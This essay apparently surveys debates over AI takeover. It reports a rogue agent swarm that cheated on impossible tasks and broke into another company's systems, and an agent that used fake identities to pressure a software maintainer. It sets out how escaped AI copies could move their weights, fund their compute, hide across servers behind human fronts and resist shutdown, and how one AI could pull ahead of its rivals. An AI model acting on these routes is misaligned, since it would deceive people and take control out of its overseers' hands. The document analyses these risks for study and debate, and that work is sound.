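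Kaplan is right that the number of agents doesn't show how many different models there were, and that 1,200 copies are not 1,200 recruits with their own histories. But running the tasks one after another would have changed what happened. Agents could still have left notes for later ones, as the founder of the board did for its successor, but they could not have answered each other's questions, divided up work in progress or talked a reluctant volunteer into keeping a promise. This account doesn't depend on the agents having feelings or intentions, because the messages exist and changed what other agents did.

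Breakthrough Journal published a similar argument by two writers who say they have no special expertise in AI. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own will. They argue that the agents had learned to cheat in training, where undetected cheating earned rewards, and that OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and huge computing budgets in a poorly secured environment with the usual safeguards off. Most of this agrees with OpenAI's account. It explains where the behaviour came from but leaves open how many agents there were, since shared training can make separate agents behave alike.

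The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has described the agents as three successive "AI civilisations", which implies many minds. An article from the Brussels university VUB criticises that framing as anthropomorphic, and "civilisation" is a grand word for a few days of messages about how to pass a test. But the word conveys that the agents' customs could outlast the agents, which "program" and "hivemind" do not. When OpenAI rebuilt its system in early July, it erased an earlier message board without understanding what it was, and within days new copies of the model had built another.

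## Whether advanced AI needs a body

People who say advanced AI needs a body may mean that a machine can't become intelligent without one, that an AI without one can't affect the world much, or that an AI without robots can't manage without people. The evidence is strongly against the claim about intelligence and mostly against the claim about effects. For example, the agents in the July swarm had no bodies, yet they broke into another company's computers. The claim about managing without people is true today, but it's unclear how long it will stay true.

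### Whether intelligence needs a body to develop

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the classic case that intelligence needs a body. AI programs at the time applied explicit rules to explicit facts, and Dreyfus thought most human skill works differently. A woman making tea sees what matters in the kitchen because she has hands, gets thirsty and has used cups all her life. She doesn't need to search a list of facts about kettles. A rule-based program would need a rule for picking out the relevant facts, then another rule for when to use that one, and so on without end.

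In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued from evolution that sensing and moving are the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once an animal can do both. He pointed out that single-celled life is about 3.5 billion years old and insects are hundreds of millions of years old, but writing goes back only about 5,000 years. He therefore built robots in layers. The bottom layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and another made it head for distant places. The robots had no central map of the room and sensed it again whenever they needed information about it.

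In "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990), Stevan Harnad asked how symbols get their meaning. A person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese would find only more symbols, never the things they refer to. Harnad concluded that some symbols, but not all, have to be connected to the world through the senses. Someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "striped horse".

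Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who used to be Meta's chief AI scientist, makes the best-known current version of the argument. He doesn't insist on arms and legs, but he thinks a system has to learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data. He estimates that a large language model trains on about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second:

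16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

By LeCun's figures, a small child has already taken in as much data as the model. Much of that data is repetitive, since a wall looks the same as it did a second ago. LeCun replies that repetition helps, because a system can learn only from what is partly predictable. Children blind from birth are a harder problem for the calculation, because they receive almost none of this data and still grow up intelligent. They do have touch, hearing and a body to explore with, so their case weakens the argument from data volume more than the idea that intelligence needs a body.

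The achievements of models without bodies since then are better evidence than any of these arguments. For example, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 480* that a start-up called Physical Superintelligence ran an unreleased Anthropic model on a conjecture about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Mathematicians had been unable to prove it since 2008. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it.

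AI reached research mathematics while robots were still struggling to clear up a stranger's kitchen. If Brooks was right about the order of difficulty, robots with the practical sense of an animal should have come first. A 2016 NASA study that Clark describes relied on a similar sequence, taken from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which robots would reach the level of a lizard by 2020, a mouse by 2030, a monkey by 2040 and a human by 2050. Brooks may have been right that movement is hard, but AI did not have to master it before it could do research mathematics.

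Harnad's dictionary argument is also weaker than it looked. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2, a text-only model, the names of places around the world. They could then estimate each place's latitude and longitude from the model's internal activity with a simple linear formula. The model had never been shown a map, but people who had travelled the world wrote its training text. An embodied-cognition theorist could say that the model's grounding came from human bodies. I think that is right, but it also means that an AI doesn't need a body of its own.

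Models still do badly at tasks that require them to act in time. Realtime-Bench, which Clark also describes, consists of 30 web tasks and 20 game tasks in which a late action can spoil the result. When the researchers paused the clock while a model was thinking, strong models passed roughly 70% to 80% of the tasks. With the clock running, the best score was 36%, by GPT-6 Astra. The tasks involve no physical objects, so the gap reflects slowness more than ignorance of physics. But a robot's controller would have the same difficulty, because it can't pause physical events while it decides what to do.

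Other failures concern the physical world. Google DeepMind's Genie 4 generates scenes that a user can walk around in and change, with collisions, aerodynamics and people who respond. Clark finds it impressive but still inconsistent in a dreamlike way, which would be a serious flaw if robots practised in it.

In another of his examples, a researcher and a team of AI agents designed a new magnetic material from five elements. In the agents' simulation, its orderly arrangement of atoms broke down at about 950 kelvin (680°C). Making this kind of material takes roughly 900°C to 1,300°C, and at lower temperatures the atoms barely move, so the ordinary method would probably produce a disordered, useless material. The agents found this obstacle through simulation alone, but somebody would still have to put the ingredients in a furnace to find out whether the simulation was right.

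A body is one good source of data among several. It may well be the best source for manual skill, because people have written down little of what they know about it, but it has proved unnecessary for mathematics and programming.

### What an AI can do without a body

Software already opens valves, moves warehouse shelves and runs laboratory equipment, so the robot-safety researchers Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson overstate the limits of digital AI when they write that it acts on the physical world "only through human hands". Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, allows for this kind of control in his definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The system he describes exists only on a computer, but can use it to order materials, direct experiments, give people instructions and control existing robots.

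Most physical work still requires people, so whether an AI needs a body depends largely on whether it can get people to do things. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that an AI could pay, blackmail or trick people, or just ask them for help, and that crime bosses have run their businesses from prison. An AI could get the money by hacking, which the forum post *Memetic Judo #2* describes as a way to steal or extort money and to take control of devices and internet infrastructure. Dictators also change the world by having other people act for them.

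Unlike a dictator, an AI would start without an army of soldiers who obey partly because they expect each other to obey. But an AI with money wouldn't need an army for most purposes, because it could pay people to do physical work, and a machine shop that receives drawings and a deposit rarely checks who placed the order.

AI has already influenced what people do in small ways. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, people protested in large numbers, although Yudkowsky and Soares note that the model had only flattered its users and had not tried to recruit anyone. They also mention language models that planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and a nonexistent Halloween parade that drew hundreds of people. The parade is a weak example of an AI acting, because people ran the website that advertised it.

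In a more worrying case, the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that an agent had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes go into a shared program. Human attackers had already shown how much this tactic can achieve. In 2022, several apparently fake accounts pressed the overworked volunteer behind XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, to share control of it. A contributor calling himself Jia Tan gained that control without needing to meet the volunteer, and later hid a back door in the program. A Microsoft engineer discovered it in 2024 after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than they should.

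Holden Karnofsky considers the same scenario on a much larger scale in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), published on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines AIs no more capable than skilled people working remotely. On the estimates he uses, the computers that trained the first such model could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is thousands of times the illustrative figure given earlier for a present-day training run, because he assumes a future model that needs far more computing power to train relative to what it needs to run. He compares the copies to an equally large population of experts on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. People would rightly worry about such a planet even if none of its inhabitants could travel here.

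Karnofsky explicitly assumes that the AIs coordinate against humanity, and he leaves their reasons for doing so to another essay. Without that assumption, several hundred million AIs with different employers would be more like a labour force than an invading army. His argument shows that the lack of a body wouldn't protect people from a hostile population of AIs, but it gives no evidence about how likely such a population is.

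The best reply I know is in Steckler's *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), which points out that American military equipment is generally locked up, operated by people and disconnected from the internet. As an army company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that a swarm of agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. People have to load the larger attack drones onto catapults and switch on the small ones by hand. Armies also adopt new technology slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019.

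Steckler sees three ways for an AI to gain military power: taking over existing weapons, building its own, or getting commanders to stand down. He accepts that an AI could overcome any single obstacle but argues that together the obstacles make success unlikely. This holds for the steps within one plan. A plan with five independent steps, each with an even chance of working, succeeds about 3% of the time. But the three ways are alternatives, so adding another makes success more likely. Persuading or threatening commanders would also avoid most of the obstacles he lists, because it uses soldiers who already have access to the weapons.

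In lectures in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation, called the risk of an AI takeover within three years "high", while admitting that no model can turn this into a reliable number. In the second lecture, he listed drones and robots among the advantages AIs might have, alongside hacking, persuasion and new weapons. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he also warned in that lecture that powerful AI could commandeer robots and other infrastructure. In Patel's 2026 interview, he argued that humans could have little chance of competing with an AI system even if it were trained entirely inside a data centre.

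Christiano and Steckler disagree mainly about how much equipment people will already have connected to AI, and less about what an AI could do with a robot. Christiano's 2023 talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* describes a world in which AIs already run warehouses, factories and data centres, design robots and would fight any war. In that world, an AI wouldn't need to seize the equipment because people would have handed it over to save money. Steckler's example of the floppy disks is evidence that armies will be slow to do this. It is weaker evidence about private warehouses, where a manager can buy a fleet of robots without approval from Congress.

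### One model in many robots

Developers already use the same model to control different robots. In March 2025, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics, which is built on its Gemini language model and can produce movements as well as words. A later version, Gemini Robotics 1.5, could control a two-armed table robot, a pair of industrial arms and a humanoid called Apollo. Google reported that the other two robots could also do tasks it had taught only on the table robot. Training on one robot can therefore help another with a different body, much as copies of a model share an update to their weights.

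After extra training on each task, the first version completed an average of 79% of its attempts at six long, delicate jobs, such as folding an origami fox. It succeeded every time at packing a lunch box, which took more than two minutes. A 79% success rate is impressive in a laboratory but would be poor in a workplace, because a robot with that rate has only a 9% chance of completing ten jobs in a row.

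Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, has concentrated on getting robots to work in unfamiliar surroundings. In 2025 it tested a model called π0.5 on cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. The model did better as its training covered more homes, and with about a hundred it performed about as well as a version whose training had included the test homes. This suggests the robots were learning about homes in general rather than memorising particular rooms. Later that year the company let a newer model learn from its own attempts and from human corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, this more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failures.

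Figure, which makes humanoid robots, trained its Helix model on about 500 hours of people operating robots by remote control. In Helix's first demonstration, in February 2025, two humanoids running the same model weights put away groceries together and passed items to each other. The demonstration video did not measure how reliably they could do this. A few months later, Figure reported that Helix could sort packages in about four seconds each and turn about 95% of them so that a scanner could read the label.

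All these results come from companies that sell the robots or the models. They date from 2025, so they probably understate what the newest robots can do. They fit Yudkowsky and Soares's view that software holds robots back more than hardware does. A person with a remote control can often get a robot to do a job it can't yet do by itself, so its motors and joints must be good enough for that job.

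### Why a robot can't leave everything to a data centre

In a September 2025 interview, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, asked Luisa Rodriguez to imagine today's humanoid robots connected to a data centre, where superintelligent AIs steer their arms as they weld and screw parts together. Even a cheap robot could then use a very large model, although physical limits rule out doing all the steering from a data centre.

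Helix adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second, so each cycle lasts 5 milliseconds. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel to a data centre 1,000 km away and back, so a response would arrive two cycles late even if the computers there took no time to calculate it.

Figure divides the work between two networks on the robot. A large one, with 7 billion parameters, interprets the scene and the instruction and updates its summary of what to do 7 to 9 times a second. A much smaller one, with 80 million parameters, turns the latest summary into movements of the arms, hands and upper body 200 times a second. The large network has more than 100 milliseconds for each update, so in principle it could run in a distant data centre, but the small one has only 5 milliseconds and has to run on or near the robot.

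Google ran the larger part of the original Gemini Robotics in the cloud, with a smaller program on the robot to help generate commands. The cloud part responded in less than 160 milliseconds, and about 250 milliseconds passed between a camera image and the resulting movement. To produce 50 commands a second despite this delay, the system sent them in batches. Each batch had to cover at least 250 milliseconds, or about 13 commands, so that the robot didn't run out before the next batch arrived.

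During the delay, the robot is working from slightly old information. A cup that slips from its hand falls about 30 cm in 250 milliseconds, but only about a tenth of a millimetre in 5 milliseconds. Anything that has to react to the slip must therefore be close to the hand.

In a fleet of capable robots, each robot needs some ability to act by itself, whatever a central model does, so the fleet is unlikely to be a single mind controlling thousands of bodies. But if one model made all the plans, the robots wouldn't be fully separate either. The fleet would be more like an octopus, whose arms contain most of its neurons and can do a good deal without waiting for the brain. The fleet's designers decide how much each robot can do alone, and a design that relies heavily on the central model will stop working if the connection fails.

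### Whether AI could manage without people

An AI that runs in a data centre depends on many people to deliver fuel to power stations, repair transformers, keep the cooling water flowing and replace broken chips. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would develop a fault each year. If every fault were permanent and nobody replaced the chips, half of them would fail in a little over seven years. A restart clears many faults, so the chips might last longer, but the power supply would probably fail long before half the chips did.

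Replacing the chips is harder still. The most advanced ones require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Each machine has about 100,000 parts, which come from a long chain of suppliers. To survive without people, an AI would need robots that could do most of the work in that chain, or a simpler kind of chip that takes fewer machines to make.

In the NASA study that Clark describes, electronics production comes late in the plan for an independent robot industry. The study proposed sending 12 to 41 tonnes of machinery to the Moon, where robots would build a complete industrial base over a few decades. The first generation of machines would make gases, water, crude metals and solar cells. From the third generation, the robots' frames would be made from lunar materials, but their cameras, computers, motors and sensors would still come from Earth. Only the sixth generation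 would make all its own electronics, and those early chips would be less dense than the ones made on Earth.

The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that a hostile AI would need robotic industry comparable in size to the whole world economy to do without people, and that it would have trouble hiding that industry. The AI could conceivably start with one solar-powered server and one robot that builds a second from scrap, but then a dead battery or a fall down a staircase could end the project. An AI that cared about its own survival would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive and working until it had many robots and several places to build more.

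Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might not need robots, only a few helpers with access to a biology laboratory. They are imagining technology nobody has built yet, so their claim can't be ruled out or given much weight on present evidence.

The faster robots can build more robots, the sooner the dependence ends. In *The industrial explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025) divide the process into three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots run factories that make more robots, and finally extremely small machines assemble products almost atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar expect the first stage to increase physical output about tenfold within a few years. They estimate that individual workers become about twice as productive, better management triples output, and twice as many people do manual work. Multiplied together, these gains come to 12, which they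 round to 10 because each estimate is uncertain.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that in the first stage, an AI company might hire people who know nothing about building, and an AI could watch through their phones and tell them where each part goes. Meta's sensor gloves would take this further by measuring finger pressure and hand position. Clark can imagine an AI that has escaped human control paying people to wear them, both to get work done and to collect data for training robots.

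I find the threefold gain from management the least convincing part of the estimate. A building project often waits for permits, concrete or the customer's decision, and an AI manager can't speed all of these up. The coaching idea is more plausible, because unskilled workers lack experience more than anything else, and coaching would cheaply make up for that.

In the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar think robots could double their own numbers about once a year with existing physical technology, provided AI does all the thinking. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses standard data on American industry to estimate a similar rate for a fully automated economy. For example, suppose a set of factories and robots worth $100 million produces new factories and robots at a rate of $69 million a year, after repairs, and every new machine goes straight to work. The set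 then grows at a continuous rate of 69% a year, which doubles it in a year. Today's industry grows much more slowly, mainly because most of what it makes goes to consumers and the supply of workers to run new machines is limited.

Later doublings of the number of robots could be faster. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses the case for weekly doublings and the limits that natural resources would impose. Kokotajlo pointed out to Rodriguez that grass doubles every few weeks and algae every few hours, so physics allows machines that copy themselves quickly. He offers this as an upper limit, not a forecast. Copying a robot also requires making computer chips, which growing grass does not. Weekly doubling could not last long, because thirty weeks of it would multiply the number of robots by a billion.

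Actual robot numbers are small by comparison. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and about 4.7 million in use. Most of these are arms that stand in one place and repeat one job. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

| Starting point | Doublings to reach a billion | Time at one doubling a year |
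|---|---|---|
| 4.7 million industrial robots | 7.7 | About 8 years |
| 13,000 humanoids | 16.2 | About 16 years |

A billion robots would be fewer than one for every three workers in the world, so the table doesn't overstate the number needed for independence unless each robot did the work of several people. It may still overstate the time, because manufacturers could expand faster at first by converting other factories. Kokotajlo suggests converting car plants, as governments did to make weapons in wartime. The world makes around 90 million vehicles a year, and a typical car weighs as much as about twenty humanoids, so the metal is available. The motors are a bigger problem, because Helix controls 35 separate movements in a humanoid's upper body alone, and car factories aren't equipped to make that many small, precise joints.

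Even at these optimistic growth rates, the number of humanoids would double only three times in the three years of Christiano's warning, from 13,000 to about 100,000. An AI that took power that soon would still have to pay, persuade or force millions of people to run the power stations and chip factories. That makes sudden extermination by robots one of the less plausible near-term scenarios, but people who consider being ruled by an AI a disaster in itself would still have reason to worry.

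### The computers as a body

An AI in a data centre has something like a body, in that it can't run without physical machines. Dean Ball observes in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that the July agents' weights never left OpenAI. Somebody could therefore have found the machines and unplugged them as a last resort, though there would have been quicker ways to stop the agents.

Ball distinguishes a rogue agent, which acts without permission, from a "self-sovereign" one, a term he takes from the computer scientist Dawn Song. Song and her colleagues describe a self-sovereign AI as one that decides for itself what to do, pays for its own computing, moves its weights between providers and adapts when circumstances change. The July agents were rogue but not self-sovereign, because they didn't copy their weights or try to obtain their own computers. A self-sovereign swarm might combine models from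 several developers and rent space from dozens of cloud companies, so no single company could shut it down.

Ball considers such agents inevitable and says some people have told him they intend to release them on purpose. I think these people's intentions are the stronger reason to expect such agents, because an owner can release even an agent that would never try to escape.

Moving an AI model out of a data centre is easier than it sounds. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit a second would take a little over two hours. The copy would then need chips to run on. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill most of four chips. At an assumed rent of $4 an hour each, four chips would cost about $140,000 a year.

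Ball regards this cost as the only limit on self-copying inherent to AI. Ordinary computer viruses spread on machines whose owners pay for the electricity without noticing. A large model would have to earn the money to run, steal it or find someone willing to pay. Ball expects some agents to do online piecework for low pay and others to turn to crime, though he is very unsure how many could support themselves either way.

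Escaped copies of an AI wouldn't have to stay close together, because each complete copy can run by itself. Developers are also learning to train models on computers that are far apart. Clark reports that the start-up Core Automation trained one with 160 chips in the United States and 160 in Asia, about 9,000 miles away, combining their results only once every 50 training steps. So an AI that had left its developer's computers might eventually be able to improve itself without needing all its chips in one large building.

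Once there are many copies, switching them all off requires finding every one. If investigators have a 99% chance of finding any one copy, and a hundred copies are hidden independently, the chance of finding all of them is 37%. Any copy they missed could copy itself again. Karnofsky adds that AIs might persuade human allies to rent servers and buildings for them. Such an "AI headquarters" would officially belong to a person, and the police might have no obvious reason to look inside.

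Even if every copy of the AI were in a known building, people would have to agree to turn it off. Christiano warned in his second lecture, according to BetaKit, that such agreement could be hard to get while rivals kept using AI, especially if the AI interfered with the discussion. The owner of a swarm that only attacks other companies would lose little by stopping it. Switching off a model that also schedules surgeons and balances the power grid would be much harder, because those services would stop too.

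## Whether one AI would pull ahead of the rest

People can switch off an AI more easily if another one can take over its work. Whether a replacement exists depends on how far the best system gets ahead of its rivals and how long it keeps that lead.

The best-known argument that one system could leave the others behind comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It has four steps:

1. One project builds an AI somewhat better than anyone else's.
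2. That AI helps to design a better one, which is a better designer in turn, so the lead grows.
3. The lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage, large enough for its holder to take control of the world.
4. The holder uses the advantage to stop its rivals and forms a singleton.

The step from having a lead to using it to take control may seem the weakest in the argument, since the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use them to rule the world. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) summarises Bostrom's answer that an AI would be less restrained than a human organisation. A government may be satisfied with the power it has, doubt that an attack would work, or fail to get its own officials to cooperate. An AI that wanted as much of something as possible, and whose parts all wanted the same thing, would have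 fewer reasons not to use its lead.

Wu objects that an AI with several goals might not find controlling the world the best way to achieve them. Wu also thinks the American lead over the Soviet Union was too small to be decisive. If so, the American example is little reassurance, because it doesn't show what a country would do with a decisive advantage.

Bostrom also expects an AI project to keep secrets better than a human organisation, because the parts of an AI have no private interests and won't defect to a competitor. The July swarm is evidence against this, since most of its agents shared the same weights but still had their own tasks to protect. AI companies also still have human employees, who can leak secrets when they change jobs or talk to friends.

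In 2005, Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He set no date, and a world government would count as a singleton, so the claim is weaker than it sounds. He based it partly on a historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. The recent trend is less clear, since the United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today. For AI, the argument rests mostly on the second and third steps, and simple mathematics can show the conditions under which they hold.

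### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose everyone's capability doubles every d months and the leader is τ (tau) months ahead. The leader is then always 2^(τ/d) times as capable as its nearest rival. With a three-month lead and a four-month doubling time, the ratio is 2^(3/4), or about 1.7.

Suppose capability is measured by the length of the tasks an AI can finish, and the leader can finish tasks that take ten days when its rival can finish tasks that take six. A year later, after three doublings, they would manage 80 days and 48. The gap would have grown from 4 days to 32, but the ratio would be the same, and the rival would still be three months behind.

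Whether 1.7 is a large advantage depends on what the number measures. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI that improves itself, gives the example of chess programs. Their progress looks steady on the usual Elo scale but exponential when measured by their odds of beating a given player. If a contest between two AIs worked like chess, with the odds of winning equal to the ratio of their capabilities, the leader would win 63% of the time. To win ten times for every loss, it would need a lead of about 13 months. On these assumptions, a lead of a few months gives only a modest advantage, but nobody knows whether a real conflict would follow this rule.

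The picture changes if progress feeds on itself more strongly. A common way to model this is

dx/dt = kx^(1+ε)

where x is capability, k sets the overall speed, and ε (epsilon) describes how much each improvement speeds up the next. When ε is 0, growth is exponential. When ε is above 0, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and capability reaches infinity on a definite date.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes an early example by Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers work on doubling the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, because the researchers now think twice as fast, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. They complete infinitely many doublings by the end of the fourth year. This is the case where ε is 1.

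If the leader is s months from its blow-up date and a rival follows the same curve τ months later, the leader is

(1 + τ/s)^(1/ε)

times as capable. This ratio has no upper limit as s approaches zero.

| Time left for the leader | Ratio if ε = 1 | Ratio if ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 4 | 16 |
| 3 days | about 31 | about 960 |

The table assumes a lead of three months throughout. (The ratios are higher for the smaller ε because weaker feedback can only reach infinity on the same date if capability is already growing faster.)

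A year before the blow-up, the two systems are closer in the table than in the exponential case, so a close race today doesn't rule out a runaway winner later. If ε is 1, the leader would reach the ten-to-one odds of the chess example only in the last ten days before the blow-up.

If ε is below 0, each improvement makes the next one harder to get, and a head start matters less over time. If ε is −0.5, for example, capability grows with the square of time. A leader that started three months before its rival would be 1.8 times as capable as the rival after a year, but only 1.1 times as capable after five years.

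### Why the lead would stop growing

No AI will become infinitely capable, so growth must depart from the projected curve before the blow-up date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* focuses on what it calls the generation time, which is the time from one AI to the improved AI it helps to build. A blow-up requires infinitely many generations in a finite time. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on would allow this, because their total never exceeds two years. If the times were instead 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total would grow without limit, and there would be no blow-up however much each generation improved on the last.

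Training a large model, making chips and running experiments all take time, so according to the paper, generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. If they don't, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, but one AI could still gain a large lead. Suppose each generation takes three months and raises capability from x to x + x². A leader that starts at 1 reaches 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 over a year. A rival one generation behind has reached 42, so the ratio between them has grown from 2 after the first generation to 43.

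A ceiling on capability would have a stronger effect. If the leader reached a practical limit, its rival would reach the same limit three months later, and the ratio of their capabilities would fall back to 1. The advantage would be temporary unless the leader used it. On this view, the leader has to stop the others before they catch up, so the third and fourth steps of Bostrom's argument have to happen within about the length of the original lead.

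Diminishing returns might also keep ε from ever rising above 0. In the economic models that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* discusses, AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and x is the efficiency with which they use those chips. In that case

ε = λ − β

where λ is the "stepping on toes" parameter for adding researchers and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If λ is between 0.5 and 0.7, as Ord estimates for agent swarms, research runs away only if β is lower than that. These models leave out gains in intelligence, so the true feedback could be stronger. They also leave out the money and electricity needed to run more experiments.

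### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Naam's doubts about runaway improvement rest partly on OpenAI's records of its own research. He reports that OpenAI's models completed, without help, 86% of tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. At that rate, if each success were independent, a model would complete ten such tasks in a row only 22% of the time. He also notes that Anthropic reported no research tasks that its AI had completed entirely by itself.

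An AI can speed up research long before it can do research alone. In a May review of Anthropic's case that automated research posed little risk, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking this possibility. METR also thought Anthropic's survey of how people used its models was too small and coarse to show much about the overall risk.

METR has since studied Anthropic from the inside, and the blogger Zvi describes the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI). Capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times). Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR, which ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

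This is the best evidence so far for the second step of Bostrom's argument, but outsiders can't check it properly. METR used Anthropic's private data and capability index, and Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published version. And a single doubling in speed could be either the start of growth with ε above 0 or a one-off gain from better tools.

Noahpinion also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. That means β is above 0, but it doesn't show that β is above λ, which would prevent a runaway. By contrast, Patel expects AI to improve at AI research as it did at mathematics, where models that couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 were solving famous problems three years later. The comparison is incomplete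 because a computer can check a proof in minutes but may need weeks of training to test a new method.

Even if AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic pulls ahead only if its rivals don't speed up as much. Suppose a company three months ahead moved at twice its rivals' pace for six months. Its lead would grow to nine months. If capability doubles every four months at the rivals' pace, the company would go from 1.7 times as capable as its rivals to 4.8 times. But OpenAI also uses its models for research, and METR's report on Anthropic can't show which company is accelerating faster.

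### The case for many AIs

The economist Robin Hanson made the classic case against a single winner in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought one project might discover how to make an AI improve itself and then pass everyone else, much as humans surpassed chimpanzees despite having similarly designed brains. Hanson replied that farming and industry had also made growth much faster, and both had spread far beyond the people who started them. He expected AI to depend on a huge number of separate improvements, which projects would buy, sell and copy. A project that worked in isolation would have to reinvent what the others shared.

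Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson described later developments very well. Yudkowsky was closer on design, because one general training method produced skill in law, chemistry and programming without a separate invention for each. Hanson was closer on how the industry would develop. Leading models came from companies that spent billions, bought chips from the same suppliers and hired one another's staff, and several of these companies reached similar results within months of one another.

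In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether self-improvement needs a single AI. AI research consists of tasks such as writing code, designing experiments and testing models, and a different system can automate each one. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services, where software does every kind of intellectual work, including developing new software. Advances in AI could then speed up further advances without any system that improves itself or has a goal beyond its current job.

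On Drexler's account, a dominant AI agent is less necessary, but one company could still become dominant by owning all the services. People might also connect the services into a long-running agent so that they don't have to manage whole projects themselves.

Wu adds that turning a discovery into power takes time. Scientists in Germany split the uranium atom in 1938, but nobody tested an atomic bomb until July 1945. During such a delay, rivals only need enough capability to resist the leader, which usually takes less than matching everything it can do. Wu also notes that a leader might not know about every competitor, and it can't disable a project it hasn't found.

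Software attacks could shorten the delay a good deal. The July agents broke into Hugging Face within days, so an AI with a three-month lead would have time to try to break into its rivals' training runs. But it would probably face defenders using AI almost as good as itself. If strength adds up the way chips and money do, two rivals that pooled their resources could outweigh the leader at a ratio of 1.7, while at a ratio of 43 it would take more than forty.

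### How slow progress could still produce a winner

Kokotajlo tried to show that a single project could win even without a sudden explosion in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). For the sake of argument, he accepted Christiano's prediction that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast.

Kokotajlo claimed that since the Industrial Revolution began, a 30-year lead in technology has often been enough to conquer the world. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships appeared. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the whole world of 1910. If history moved 10 times as fast, a three-year lead should give the same advantage, and at 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months should be enough.

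Kokotajlo argues that one project could pull ahead even if, as critics usually object, it can't invent more than the rest of the world combined. Every project can use the ideas that others publish, so the project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with. It makes new discoveries slightly faster than the others, keeps those secret too, and moves further ahead. Spies won't necessarily close the gap. The Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive advantage this way at 30% or more.

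The argument mistakenly treats a lead in ideas as a lead in time, as Kokotajlo later acknowledged. Suppose the whole field discovers 100 ideas a month and the leader has 300 secret ones, so rivals need three months to catch up. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a month, the same 300 secrets give a lead of only nine days, and the leader needs 3,000 to stay three months ahead. When most progress is public, a general acceleration therefore shortens leads by itself.

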